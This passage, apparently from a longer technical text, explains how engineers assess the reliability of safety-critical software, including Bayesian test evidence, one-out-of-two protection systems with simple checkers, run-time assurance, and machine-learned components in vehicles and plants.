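They are more lenient towards hardware and consider it reasonable to assume that electrically isolated processors fail independently, though they admit that nobody can prove or test this. So a claim of one hardware failure in a billion hours also depends partly on an argument about what the parts share. The flood at Fukushima shows how such an argument can be wrong.

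### Evidence other than tests

Companies often argue that a program is reliable because they developed it by a good method. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and an observer had no opinion of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That probability is 92 per cent after ten successes and reaches 99 per cent after 98 successes. Success means that the program met its very strict target, which nobody can confirm until the program has been in use for a long time.

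There is also little evidence for particular methods. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what reliability its recommended practices deliver. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, sees very little empirical support for linking compliance with the standard to its failure-rate bands. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) expresses doubt that existing development methods, even with many more reviews and tests, can dependably deliver complex applications. Careful development may still lower the failure rate, but nobody knows by how much.

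Experience with an earlier product helps to demonstrate a new one's reliability if the two are sufficiently similar. Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software, and ask, for example, how far experience with an automatic landing system should count as evidence for a fly-by-wire system. Even a good record for one product may end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

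A mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its specification for every input, which tests can rarely do. But the person or tool producing the proof can make a mistake, and a faulty proof leaves the failure rate unknown. A proof also relies on a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Proof tools have improved since 1993, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They proposed treating good development practice as evidence that a program may have no faults, not as evidence for a particular failure rate.

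Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic about proof. They describe a 2018 trial in which the organisers planted 48 errors in software for six automotive functions. Manual review, a commercial checking tool and a proof-based tool each found all 48. The proof-based tool, which is made by the company Tudor works for, also found an error that nobody had planted, and it was 60 to 80 per cent faster. The trial suggests that proof saves labour, but it gives little indication of how many dangerous mistakes each method would miss in practice, because all three found every planted error.

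### Combining the evidence

A carefully developed program that also passes a long test deserves more confidence than either fact alone justifies. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to calculate how much more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the PFD is at most 0.0001. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the worst prediction after the test results.

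Before testing, the worst distribution puts the remaining 10 per cent of belief on a program that fails every time. If the program passes 4,600 tests, that possibility is ruled out, and the worst distribution instead puts the 10 per cent on a PFD of about 0.0003, which is high enough to matter but low enough to pass all the tests about one time in five. Salako and Muhammad's formula for failure-free tests then gives a chance of failure on the next demand of at most 0.00011. An observer who began by considering every PFD equally likely would get 0.00022 from the same tests, so the evidence about development halves the figure. Passing more tests cannot bring the worst case below 0.0001, because the assessor never claimed that the program was better than that.

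A stronger starting belief helps more. If the assessor were 90 per cent sure that the PFD was at most one in a billion, the worst case after 4,600 tests would be about 0.0000085. This is 8,500 times the believed figure, and almost all of the worst-case value comes from the 10 per cent of doubt. The example agrees with Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 conclusion that combined evidence supports a stronger claim, but one still well short of the strictest targets.

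*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions that the method can also be used when software moves to a new setting, if evidence suggests that the software will be no worse there than before. But Salako and Muhammad stress that a distribution that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

The basic calculation also assumes that test results are independent. If an unusual sequence of readings puts a program into a bad state, its failures come in clusters, and a long run of successes may only mean that the testers never triggered a cluster. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and they show how an assessor can include doubt about that assumption in the calculation.

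### Doubt about the argument itself

Any calculated failure probability depends on an argument that might be wrong. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(failure) = P(A) × P(failure if A) + P(not A) × P(failure if not A)

Suppose the calculated failure rate in a safety case is one per billion hours, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious mistake and the system actually fails once per 100,000 hours. The possible mistake adds 0.001 × 0.00001, or one failure per 100 million hours, to the expected failure rate. This is ten times the calculated rate. Further redundancy that lowered the calculated rate to one per trillion hours would hardly change the total, so the company would gain more by having somebody check the argument for mistakes.

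Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg applied this reasoning to scientific arguments that put the risk of a catastrophe close to zero. In engineering, Littlewood and Strigini discuss a cautious version, in which the designer estimates the probability that an assumption holds and treats every violation as a failure. If the assumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the designer cannot claim a probability of failure on demand below 0.001.

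When the calculated failure rate is tiny, the possibility that the argument is too pessimistic doesn't cancel out the possibility that it is too optimistic. If the calculated rate is one in a billion, allowing for a lower true rate reduces the average by at most one in a billion, but allowing for a higher one can raise it by thousands of times as much.

The numbers in the second term are harder to estimate. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, and engineers have little data on how often safety arguments contain serious mistakes. Any estimate will be rough, but omitting the term sets it to zero, which is surely too low.

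### Whether software should have a failure probability

Littlewood and Strigini consider probability the natural way to reason about these uncertainties. People who disagree about certification methods also disagree about which method makes accidents rarer, which is a question about probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that some practitioners they respect think estimating such probabilities is infeasible for design faults and tempts people to delude themselves.

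Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version experiment with John Knight, argues in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013) that safety is not a property of software, because software is an abstraction and cannot cause physical damage by itself. In her view, whether a program is safe depends on its logic, the hardware, the controlled system and the environment, so a change in any of them can make the same program dangerous. Her example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 but flew a steeper trajectory, outside the conditions in which the software had worked. If she is right, a failure rate stated for a program without its context of use has no meaning for safety.

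Defenders of probabilities can accept most of this, since a PFD already refers to one operating profile. The practical dispute is whether engineers can describe that profile well enough, and Daniels and Tudor think they usually can't. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for about 35,000 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program might run perfectly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run because a counter overflows.

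Neither program has had a proper statistical test. Testers who drew 4,600 dates at random from a four-year cycle would have a 96 per cent chance of including 29 February. But they would first have to realise that the date affects the first program and the number of earlier runs affects the second. The examples are a good argument against counting hours in service as independent tests, but a weaker one against using probabilities at all. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the calculation may be valid for simple software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A shutdown system that only compares a pressure with a threshold is close to this.

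### Why airliners are so reliable

Aviation regulators certify software without assigning it a failure rate. Their main standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for how developers build and check software, and states that meeting them does not imply any particular failure rate. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini criticised the same policy in an earlier edition of the standard, arguing that regulators required an extremely low failure probability, conceded that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted weaker evidence.

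Daniels and Tudor answer that the policy has worked. About 27,000 jet airliners were in service when they wrote. In nearly thirty years, accident investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger jet to software that met the standard but failed to implement its requirements.

Bishop puts worldwide jet traffic at about 50 million flight hours a year. Thirty years at that level without a loss would give 1.5 billion hours, enough to support a loss rate below two per billion hours with 95 per cent confidence. The relevant total is smaller because traffic was lighter in the earlier years and many aircraft had older software.

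The safety record of airliners is also far better than testing could have demonstrated. Bishop supposes that each of an aircraft's 100 critical systems only just meets a demonstrable rate of one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours. There would then be about 500,000 fatal airliner accidents a year, compared with the actual total of about 40 airliner accidents from all causes.

However, the claim excludes failures in which the software did what its requirements specified, as MCAS did in both 737 MAX crashes. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software followed requirements to delay the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor agree that requirements are the weak point.

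The record also doesn't show what made the software reliable. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, attributes it mostly to learning from experience. Each tenfold increase in reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer, and tests and models eventually miss some of them. In his account, manufacturers calculated what they could, then studied accidents and near misses to find what they had overlooked. They also kept new aircraft close to old designs, often giving up attractive innovations, so that the lessons still applied.

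If Downer is right, a manufacturer cannot make a radically new product as reliable by following the same standard. He also doubts that regulators can enforce these habits, because someone always has to judge whether a change is a "light modification". In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because workers had left out bolts. He sees this as a sign that Boeing's culture has weakened, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from a small sample. His explanation fits the history, but he offers no measurement that separates the effect of learning from the effect of certification.

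Bishop models how much repairs in service could contribute to safety. Suppose the software has one dangerous fault, engineers have a one-in-ten chance of removing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The fault then causes ten failures on average before engineers remove it, and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 accidents. This holds for a fleet of any size if airlines ground it during each repair attempt. In his example of a growing fleet that keeps flying during each three-month attempt, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021. Over five years of sales, that is at most about 1.3 accidents per billion operating hours, although tests had shown only that the software failed less than once in 10,000 hours.

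Bishop's inputs are estimates, and he assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. In his model, learning would come too late if every failure caused an accident, because the same fault would cause ten accidents before engineers removed it. Early passengers also bear more of the risk than later ones. Bishop notes that regulators do not currently accept arguments of this type.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly set a less strict requirement for a system's first years. This would be a political decision about acceptable risk, and nobody would have to overstate the technical evidence to support it. Some requirements have instead become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one in ten million, and a reactor design proposed for Britain some twenty years later needed one in a billion.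 Demonstrating the latter figure at 99 per cent confidence by testing alone would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, allowed no claim of a PFD below 0.0001 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower figure also had to have separate protection.

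## Pairing a complex system with a simple checker

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone, an arrangement called one-out-of-two. The primary system's computers run about 100,000 lines of software, partly because the system also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts to stay available. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software.

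Two complex programs tend to fail on the same hard demands, so engineers cannot multiply their probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) to get the PFD of the pair. At Sizewell B, the secondary system is far simpler than the primary one. Nobody could credibly claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of software contain no mistakes, but an assessor might believe that the secondary system has none. Littlewood and Rushby showed that a pair like this is much easier to assess because the simpler system may be free of mistakes.

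### The figures for two reactors

According to Littlewood and Rushby, the primary system at Sizewell B needed a PFD no worse than 0.001. The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, a 2009 review of a later reactor design, gives 0.0001 for the same system on its own. Both figures may be right, since Littlewood and Rushby describe a requirement and the regulator describes a claim, but neither source explains the difference.

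For the most frequent faults, the regulator gives the two systems together a PFD of one in ten million, the same figure as Littlewood and Strigini. None of these sources gives a figure for the secondary system alone. If the designers multiplied the two systems' PFDs to get the combined figure, the secondary system needed a PFD of one in a thousand by the regulator's figures, or one in ten thousand by Littlewood and Rushby's.

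The later design was the UK EPR, from EDF and Areva. The companies themselves claimed the one-in-a-billion figure for its protection. It is the product of two failure probabilities, 0.00001 for one computer platform and 0.0001 for another. The Health and Safety Executive doubted both probabilities. The first was below 0.0001, the lowest that nuclear guidance normally allows for a computer-based system, and the second was at that limit. Multiplying them is valid only if the platforms fail independently, but the same company had originally developed both platforms. Less important systems could also send signals to the protection system that might interfere with it.

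EDF and Areva could not easily lower their reliability claims, because their own study found that more credible figures would push the estimated risk close to or beyond the regulator's limits. The regulator suggested a hardware backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland. By the time of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), the companies had lowered their claims and added a non-computerised backup to the UK EPR, as Sizewell B had. The regulator still wanted them to justify the new figures, both for each system and for the combination. It accepted the revised case in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), after further changes that included diverse processing of the sensor signals.

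### Why the product is an upper bound

Channel A is the complex system, and channel B is the simple checker. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if its design will never cause a dangerous failure, however many demands it receives. A perfect channel can still violate a minor requirement. Its hardware can also fail at random, for example when a wire corrodes, so engineers have to account for those failures separately.

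B is either perfect or imperfect, and nobody can be certain which. Its *probability of imperfection* can be understood as the fraction of channels that would contain at least one dangerous fault, out of all those that comparable teams might build for the same job with the same methods.

Let pA be the PFD of channel A and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect. The proof has three steps.

1. The pair fails on a demand only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

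   P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

2. B was perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. Learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about which demand will come, or whether A will fail on it:

   P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = pA

3. Multiplying this by the probability that B is imperfect gives

   P(pair fails) ≤ pA × pB

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most one in 100,000.

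*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the second step with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every possible demand, coloured black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program B's developers might have written, coloured black if the program is faulty. Building B is like drawing a ball from the second urn, and each demand is like drawing one from the first. The two draws are independent, so whether A fails on a demand does not depend on whether B is faulty.

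With two ordinary channels, an assessor would also need to know how strongly a demand's difficulty for one channel is related to its difficulty for the other, and assessors almost never know this. Whether channel B is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, so it cannot vary with difficulty.

The bound holds even when the failures overlap as much as possible. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and A fails on one in ten of those and never on the others. B has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, which would make it fail on every hard demand.

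- A's PFD is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- B's PFD, averaged over the channels its developers might have built, is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- The product of the two PFDs is 0.0000001.
- The pair's true PFD is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, because a faulty B fails on every demand that defeats A.

In this example, multiplying A's PFD by B's probability of imperfection gives the pair's exact PFD, while multiplying the two PFDs gives a result a hundred times too low. In most real pairs, a faulty B would still handle some of the demands on which A fails, so the true PFD would be below the bound given by A's PFD times B's probability of imperfection.

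### Evidence that a channel is perfect

The theorem lets assessors estimate how likely channel B is to be perfect instead of working out how the two channels' failures are related. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel. The supporting evidence would include a precise statement of what the channel must never do, a machine-checked proof that its program obeys that statement, and tests with no failures. If the final tests or the proof reveal a fault, the claim no longer holds and the developers have to replace the channel.

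A proof can still rest on a faulty tool or a wrong specification. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, describes a probability of imperfection of about 0.001 as defensible even after allowing for such mistakes.

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of estimating this probability, and few companies have built enough comparable channels to measure it, so for now a figure such as 0.01 is an expert's judgement. It is still easier to defend than a PFD of one in a million for a complex program, because a reviewer can read all of a small design.

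### When the assessor's doubts are linked

The theorem treats pA and pB as known, but an assessor has only estimates of them, and the same thing may make both estimates too optimistic.

Suppose an assessor gives a 90 per cent chance that the engineers understood the reactor's behaviour well. If they did, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001. If they did not, pA is 0.0091 and pB is 0.091. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as in the example above, and their product is 0.00001. But the average of the products is about 0.00008, eight times higher, because both channels are more likely to fail if the engineers misunderstood the reactor.

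Littlewood and Rushby argue that only a shared cause, such as a misread requirement or a common mechanism, should link the two doubts. They put all such causes into one number, C, and assume the worst about it: if a shared cause exists, A fails on every demand and B is certainly imperfect. The bound becomes

P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of the two probabilities when no shared cause exists. The table shows how the result depends on the three numbers. The first row is Littlewood and Rushby's example, and the second is from the textbook chapter.

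| C | PA | PB | Bound on the pair's PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The value of 10⁻⁵ for C comes from British nuclear guidance, which recommends claiming no lower probability for common-cause faults. With that value, improving the channels soon stops helping, and no pair can reach the 10⁻⁷ claimed for Sizewell B. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ might be plausible for the shared causes alone, but they use 10⁻⁵ to also cover any remaining link between the assessor's doubts. They suggest that claims of extreme reliability may deserve suspicion, or that their method may be too crude for such claims because it combines real shared causes and linked doubts in one number.

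Their argument that only shared causes matter is open to question. They reason that a machine-checked proof covers easy and hard demands alike, so A's trouble with hard demands is no reason to doubt B. Zhao and colleagues, who include Littlewood, accept that seeing A fail may reduce an assessor's belief in B by suggesting that the whole problem is difficult. If Zhao and colleagues are right, C has to cover more than misread requirements and shared parts, and an assessor has less reason to give it a small value.

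Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a method that needs no assumption about how the doubts are linked. They summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 0.0001, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5 + 10 = 15 per cent. The assessor can therefore be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair's PFD is below 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million.

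The remaining 15 per cent matters a great deal to anyone who needs an expected failure rate. In a similar example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.00001 and equally confident that the probability that B is faulty is below 0.01. In the worst case, both 5 per cent doubts refer to the same situation, in which A always fails and B is certainly faulty. The expected PFD could then be as high as 0.05, which is useless for a reactor. If the assessor can also rule out values above 0.001 for A and 0.1 for B, the worst case falls to about 0.000005. Ruling out extreme values therefore helps far more than slightly improving the best estimate.

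### Nearly perfect channels

Testing is poor evidence that a program is perfect, because a program with a tiny probability of failure on demand is almost as likely to complete a long run of tests without failure. Under the cautious assumptions that Zhao and colleagues used in earlier work, even an endless run of successes would not raise an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect.

They therefore call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its PFD is at most some very small number ε. If B is quasi-perfect, the pair fails no more often than B does, so its PFD is at most ε. If B is not, the earlier argument applies. Let pB now be the probability that B is not quasi-perfect:

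P(pair fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

With ε at zero, this is the original theorem.

The choice of ε depends on the use. Zhao and colleagues imagine a reactor that needs its protection system twice a year for fifty years. A channel with a PFD of 0.0001 would have a 99 per cent chance of handling all 100 demands. But an ε of 0.0001 is too large to support a strict claim about the pair. With pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.01, the bound would be about 0.00011, nearly all of it from ε. Claiming a PFD of one in ten million for the pair would require an ε below about one in ten million.

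Successful tests make quasi-perfection more likely, but only when there are very many of them. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with ε set to one in a million. They consider two starting beliefs, that at least 22 per cent of comparable programs are perfect (roughly the share of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs that never failed) and that at least 90 per cent are. The table gives their upper bound on the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect.

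| Tests without failure | At least 22% perfect at the start | At least 90% perfect at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

A hundred thousand successful tests hardly change the first column, because a program that fails slightly more than once in a million demands would usually pass them all. Ten million successful tests nearly rule out such a program. That many may be practical for a simple channel that a computer can test quickly. If a channel takes longer to test, most of the confidence has to come from how simple it is and how well engineers have analysed it.

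### When the simple channel acts wrongly

Like the second shutdown valve on the gas vessel, channel B adds a source of unnecessary shutdowns. Littlewood and Rushby extend the idea of perfection to these failures. If B is perfect in this respect, it never acts without cause. Otherwise it acts wrongly at some rate, so

expected rate of wrongful actions = rate if B is imperfect × probability that B is imperfect

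Suppose B has a 1 in 100 chance of having an imperfection that would make it shut down the reactor wrongly once every ten years. The expected rate is then one wrongful shutdown every 1,000 years.

Preventing wrongful actions by the checker can require stronger evidence than preventing missed ones. A missed demand causes an accident only if the complex system also fails, and demands are rare. A wrongful action requires only a mistake in the checker, which can occur at any moment of normal operation. For a checker that watches a complex aircraft system, Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a probability of imperfection of 0.001 is enough to make missed failures much rarer. If a false alarm could be dangerous, the probability that the checker contains a fault that could cause one may have to be as low as one in a million. Designers can relax this requirement if they show by testing that even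 an imperfect checker would rarely raise a false alarm, or if they make false alarms harmless.

A simple checker can itself cause harm. In May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times in succession, and its main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. A monitor was checking for faults in the electronic link that carried data to the displays, and it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset of the link, which blanked the displays.

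### Run-time assurance

An aircraft has to keep flying, so a checker can disconnect a malfunctioning computer only if a backup takes over. Engineers call this combination of checker and backup *run-time assurance* because part of the evidence for safety comes from checks made while the system runs.

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version in the 1990s, the *Simplex architecture*. It has three main parts:

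- a complex controller that performs well but may contain faults
- a simple controller that performs less well but has strong evidence of safety
- a decision module that gives control to the simple controller before the complex one can cause harm

The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the system reaches a dangerous state, while the simple controller can still recover. For a drone that must stay out of an airport's airspace, the switching boundary is far enough outside that airspace for the simple controller to turn the drone around in any expected wind. Until the drone reaches the boundary, the complex controller can fly it in any way, and engineers do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe.

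In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, a standard for using this approach in unmanned aircraft, and in 2021 it broadened the standard to other aircraft systems. The standard describes how a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can keep a complex function within safe limits. Engineers can apply it to functions poorly suited to conventional certification, so it also appeals to developers of learned components. Littlewood and Rushby cite a similar recommendation from older aviation guidelines, that a system requiring Level A assurance, the highest level, can consist of a Level C working channel and a Level A monitor.

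Their reasoning carries over to these systems with a failure rate in place of the PFD. Let f be the rate at which the complex controller would break a safety limit if nobody stopped it, and q the probability that the monitor, the switch or the simple controller contains a dangerous design fault. Let M be the rate of failures from parts that the complex controller and its safeguards share. Then

rate of unsafe events ≤ M + f × q

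If the complex controller would break a limit once in 1,000 hours and q is 0.001, the second term is one unsafe event per million hours.

That figure is an average over possible monitor designs, and no actual fleet would experience it, because every aircraft of the same type carries the same monitor. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the design is sound and this kind of accident never happens, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is faulty and accidents occur throughout the fleet, as often as once in 1,000 hours in the worst case. Operators would discover the fault quickly, after some crashes. A regulator who accepts the average should also decide whether that chance of a fleet-wide fault is acceptable.

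### What the checker depends on

Even a perfect checker protects only against the condition it checks for. The A300's monitor worked as its designers intended, but a fast roll was a poor indicator of faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this kind of mismatch is a separate issue from whether the checker is perfect. An indicator may match the real danger on some occasions and not on others, so engineers have to include the indicator's own reliability in the safety case.

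Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the checker's rules from the safety case rather than from the software's detailed requirements, which often contain the mistake. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and both had known faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and detected the problem, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. The condition made the independent warning depend on the system it was supposed to check. A rule about how fuel should be distributed among the tanks would have given an earlier warning and, they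 think, few false ones.

The checker also needs trustworthy measurements. The A330 accident near Learmonth in October 2008 began when one of the aircraft's three air-data units sent false spikes in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the flight-control computers detected a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike was present when that time ran out, they accepted it as real. Twice, the computers reacted as if the angle were dangerously high and pushed the nose down. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously.

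Functions designed to protect the aircraft from too high an angle issued the nose-down commands and so caused the accident. In the run-time assurance formula, a shared sensor or filter contributes to M, which improving the checker cannot reduce. Giving the checker separate sensors removes part of M, provided that separately designed software processes their readings.

Finally, the checker must act early enough. Suppose the gas vessel must stay below 100 bar, the checker reads the pressure every half second, and its valve takes four seconds to close. The pressure may keep rising for 4.5 seconds after it passes the checker's threshold. The threshold can be no higher than 97.75 bar if the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a second, or 77.5 bar if a surge raises it by 5 bar a second.

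A vessel that normally runs at 80 bar could not use the lower threshold, because the checker would shut it down in ordinary operation. The designer could fit a faster valve or run the vessel at a lower pressure, which would cost money or reduce output. The checker could also calculate how fast the pressure is rising and adjust its threshold. That would avoid most false trips, but it would add calculations that noisy readings could distort. Each refinement of this kind makes the checker more complex and makes it harder to defend the claim that the checker is perfect.

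## Machine-learned components in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant

A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Most are neural networks, programs that use millions or billions of numbers to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a list of nearby objects. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs match a large set of examples. Engineers use learned components for tasks where nobody can write adequate rules, such as recognising pedestrians.

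A safety function needs a figure, either a probability of failure on demand (PFD) or a dangerous failure rate. The argument that a learned component can carry such a figure has four premises:

1. Engineers can specify the unsafe outcomes.
2. They know the operating profile, and it stays the same.
3. Failures have a meaningful frequency in that profile.
4. Engineers can gather enough evidence to show that the frequency is low enough.

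Two cases test them. In the first, which is invented, a fixed camera monitors the gas vessel, and a learned component closes the inlet when it detects flames. The component needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. The second, harder case is a driverless car in city traffic.

### Specifying the unsafe outcomes

Engineers can define a flame camera failure simply, as the inlet still being open after a fire has burned in view for five seconds. Anyone can judge whether a test met that definition.

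Engineers can state a safety requirement for a whole car much more easily than for its perception software. Everyone recognises a fatal crash, but nobody can work back from it to a rule for each image. The car will probably still stop if the software misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten, but it may not if the software misses the same pedestrian for two seconds. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the main obstacles to verifying such systems.

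Even the list for the whole car may be incomplete. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews. Blocking a fire engine can lead to deaths without any collision, so a target based only on crashes would not cover this harm.

### Knowing the operating profile

The flame camera points at the same wall for years. Steam, low sun and new equipment change its image, but the plant's staff can list most of these changes and test for them.

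The probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a car's software can change when the car is driven in new cities or seasons, or among drivers with different habits, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software misses one pedestrian in a million in ordinary scenes and one in 100 in some rare kind of scene. If one encounter in 100,000 happens in a rare scene, the PFD is about 0.0000011. If the company expands to a city where one encounter in 1,000 happens in such a scene, the PFD there is about 0.000011, ten times as high.

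Developers limit this problem by restricting the car to an *operational design domain*, a stated set of conditions such as dry motorways in daylight. The restriction helps only if something reliably detects that the car is about to leave the domain. Even then, unexpected situations can arise. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. They add that difficult scenes do not seem to become rarer as engineers deal with more of them.

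### Whether failures have a frequency

A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so its mistakes are systematic faults. Their probability depends on the operating profile, as it does for faults in ordinary software. In principle, a learned component is no worse in this respect, but three complications arise in practice.

Engineers can easily overestimate the evidence for a pedestrian detector by counting images instead of encounters with pedestrians. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If the images were independent and the software handled them all correctly, they would support a PFD of 0.0001 with 95 per cent confidence. But consecutive images are nearly identical, and the hour may have included only 200 encounters. Handling all 200 correctly would support a PFD of no better than 0.015 at the same confidence.

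People can also cause some failures deliberately. Researchers have made small stickers that cause image-recognition software to misread traffic signs. How often such failures occur depends on how many people want to cause them, which may change suddenly.

A component that keeps learning in service has no fixed failure rate. ISO/IEC warns that its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

### Gathering enough evidence

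By the testing formula, the flame camera must detect 300 randomly chosen fires without a miss to support a PFD of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Staging 300 varied fires is laborious but possible. Retraining the network restarts the count, as repairing a program does.

Bloomfield and Rushby put the American death rate for cars at a little over ten per billion miles. The table is based on a rate of exactly ten and an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour.

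| Target | Deaths per billion miles | Deaths per hour | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 10 times better | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
| 100 times better | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 30 billion |
| 1,000 times better | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 300 billion |

Which row applies depends on how much risk is tolerable. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought ten times better was far from enough, because even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster for the industry. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of 100 or 1,000 times better plausible. That is about as strict as, or stricter than, the aviation target of one in a billion per flight hour for a single failure condition.

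Aircraft makers meet strict targets with far less testing because they also have evidence about the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting roughly another 10*n*. Ten thousand hours of tests can thus support 100,000 hours of early service, which can support a larger fleet, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, accepts this step-by-step argument when the initial confidence has a good basis, but objects to it when it starts from testing alone.

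The initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for learned components. Nearly all the evidence then has to come from testing and service experience. Such evidence can be enough for the flame camera, because its setting is fixed, its failures are easy to define and engineers can stage the demands on it, but it can't support the stricter rows of the table for a car.

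### Two places to put the claim

Companies that want to use learned components in dangerous settings have two broad strategies. One is to make the component good enough to trust, through carefully prepared training data, extensive tests and evidence of robustness. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the *trustworthiness perspective*. They prefer the *dependability perspective*, in which engineers rely on the learned component as little as possible and base the safety claim on the conventionally engineered parts around it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call the first "safe AI" and the second "safe use of AI".

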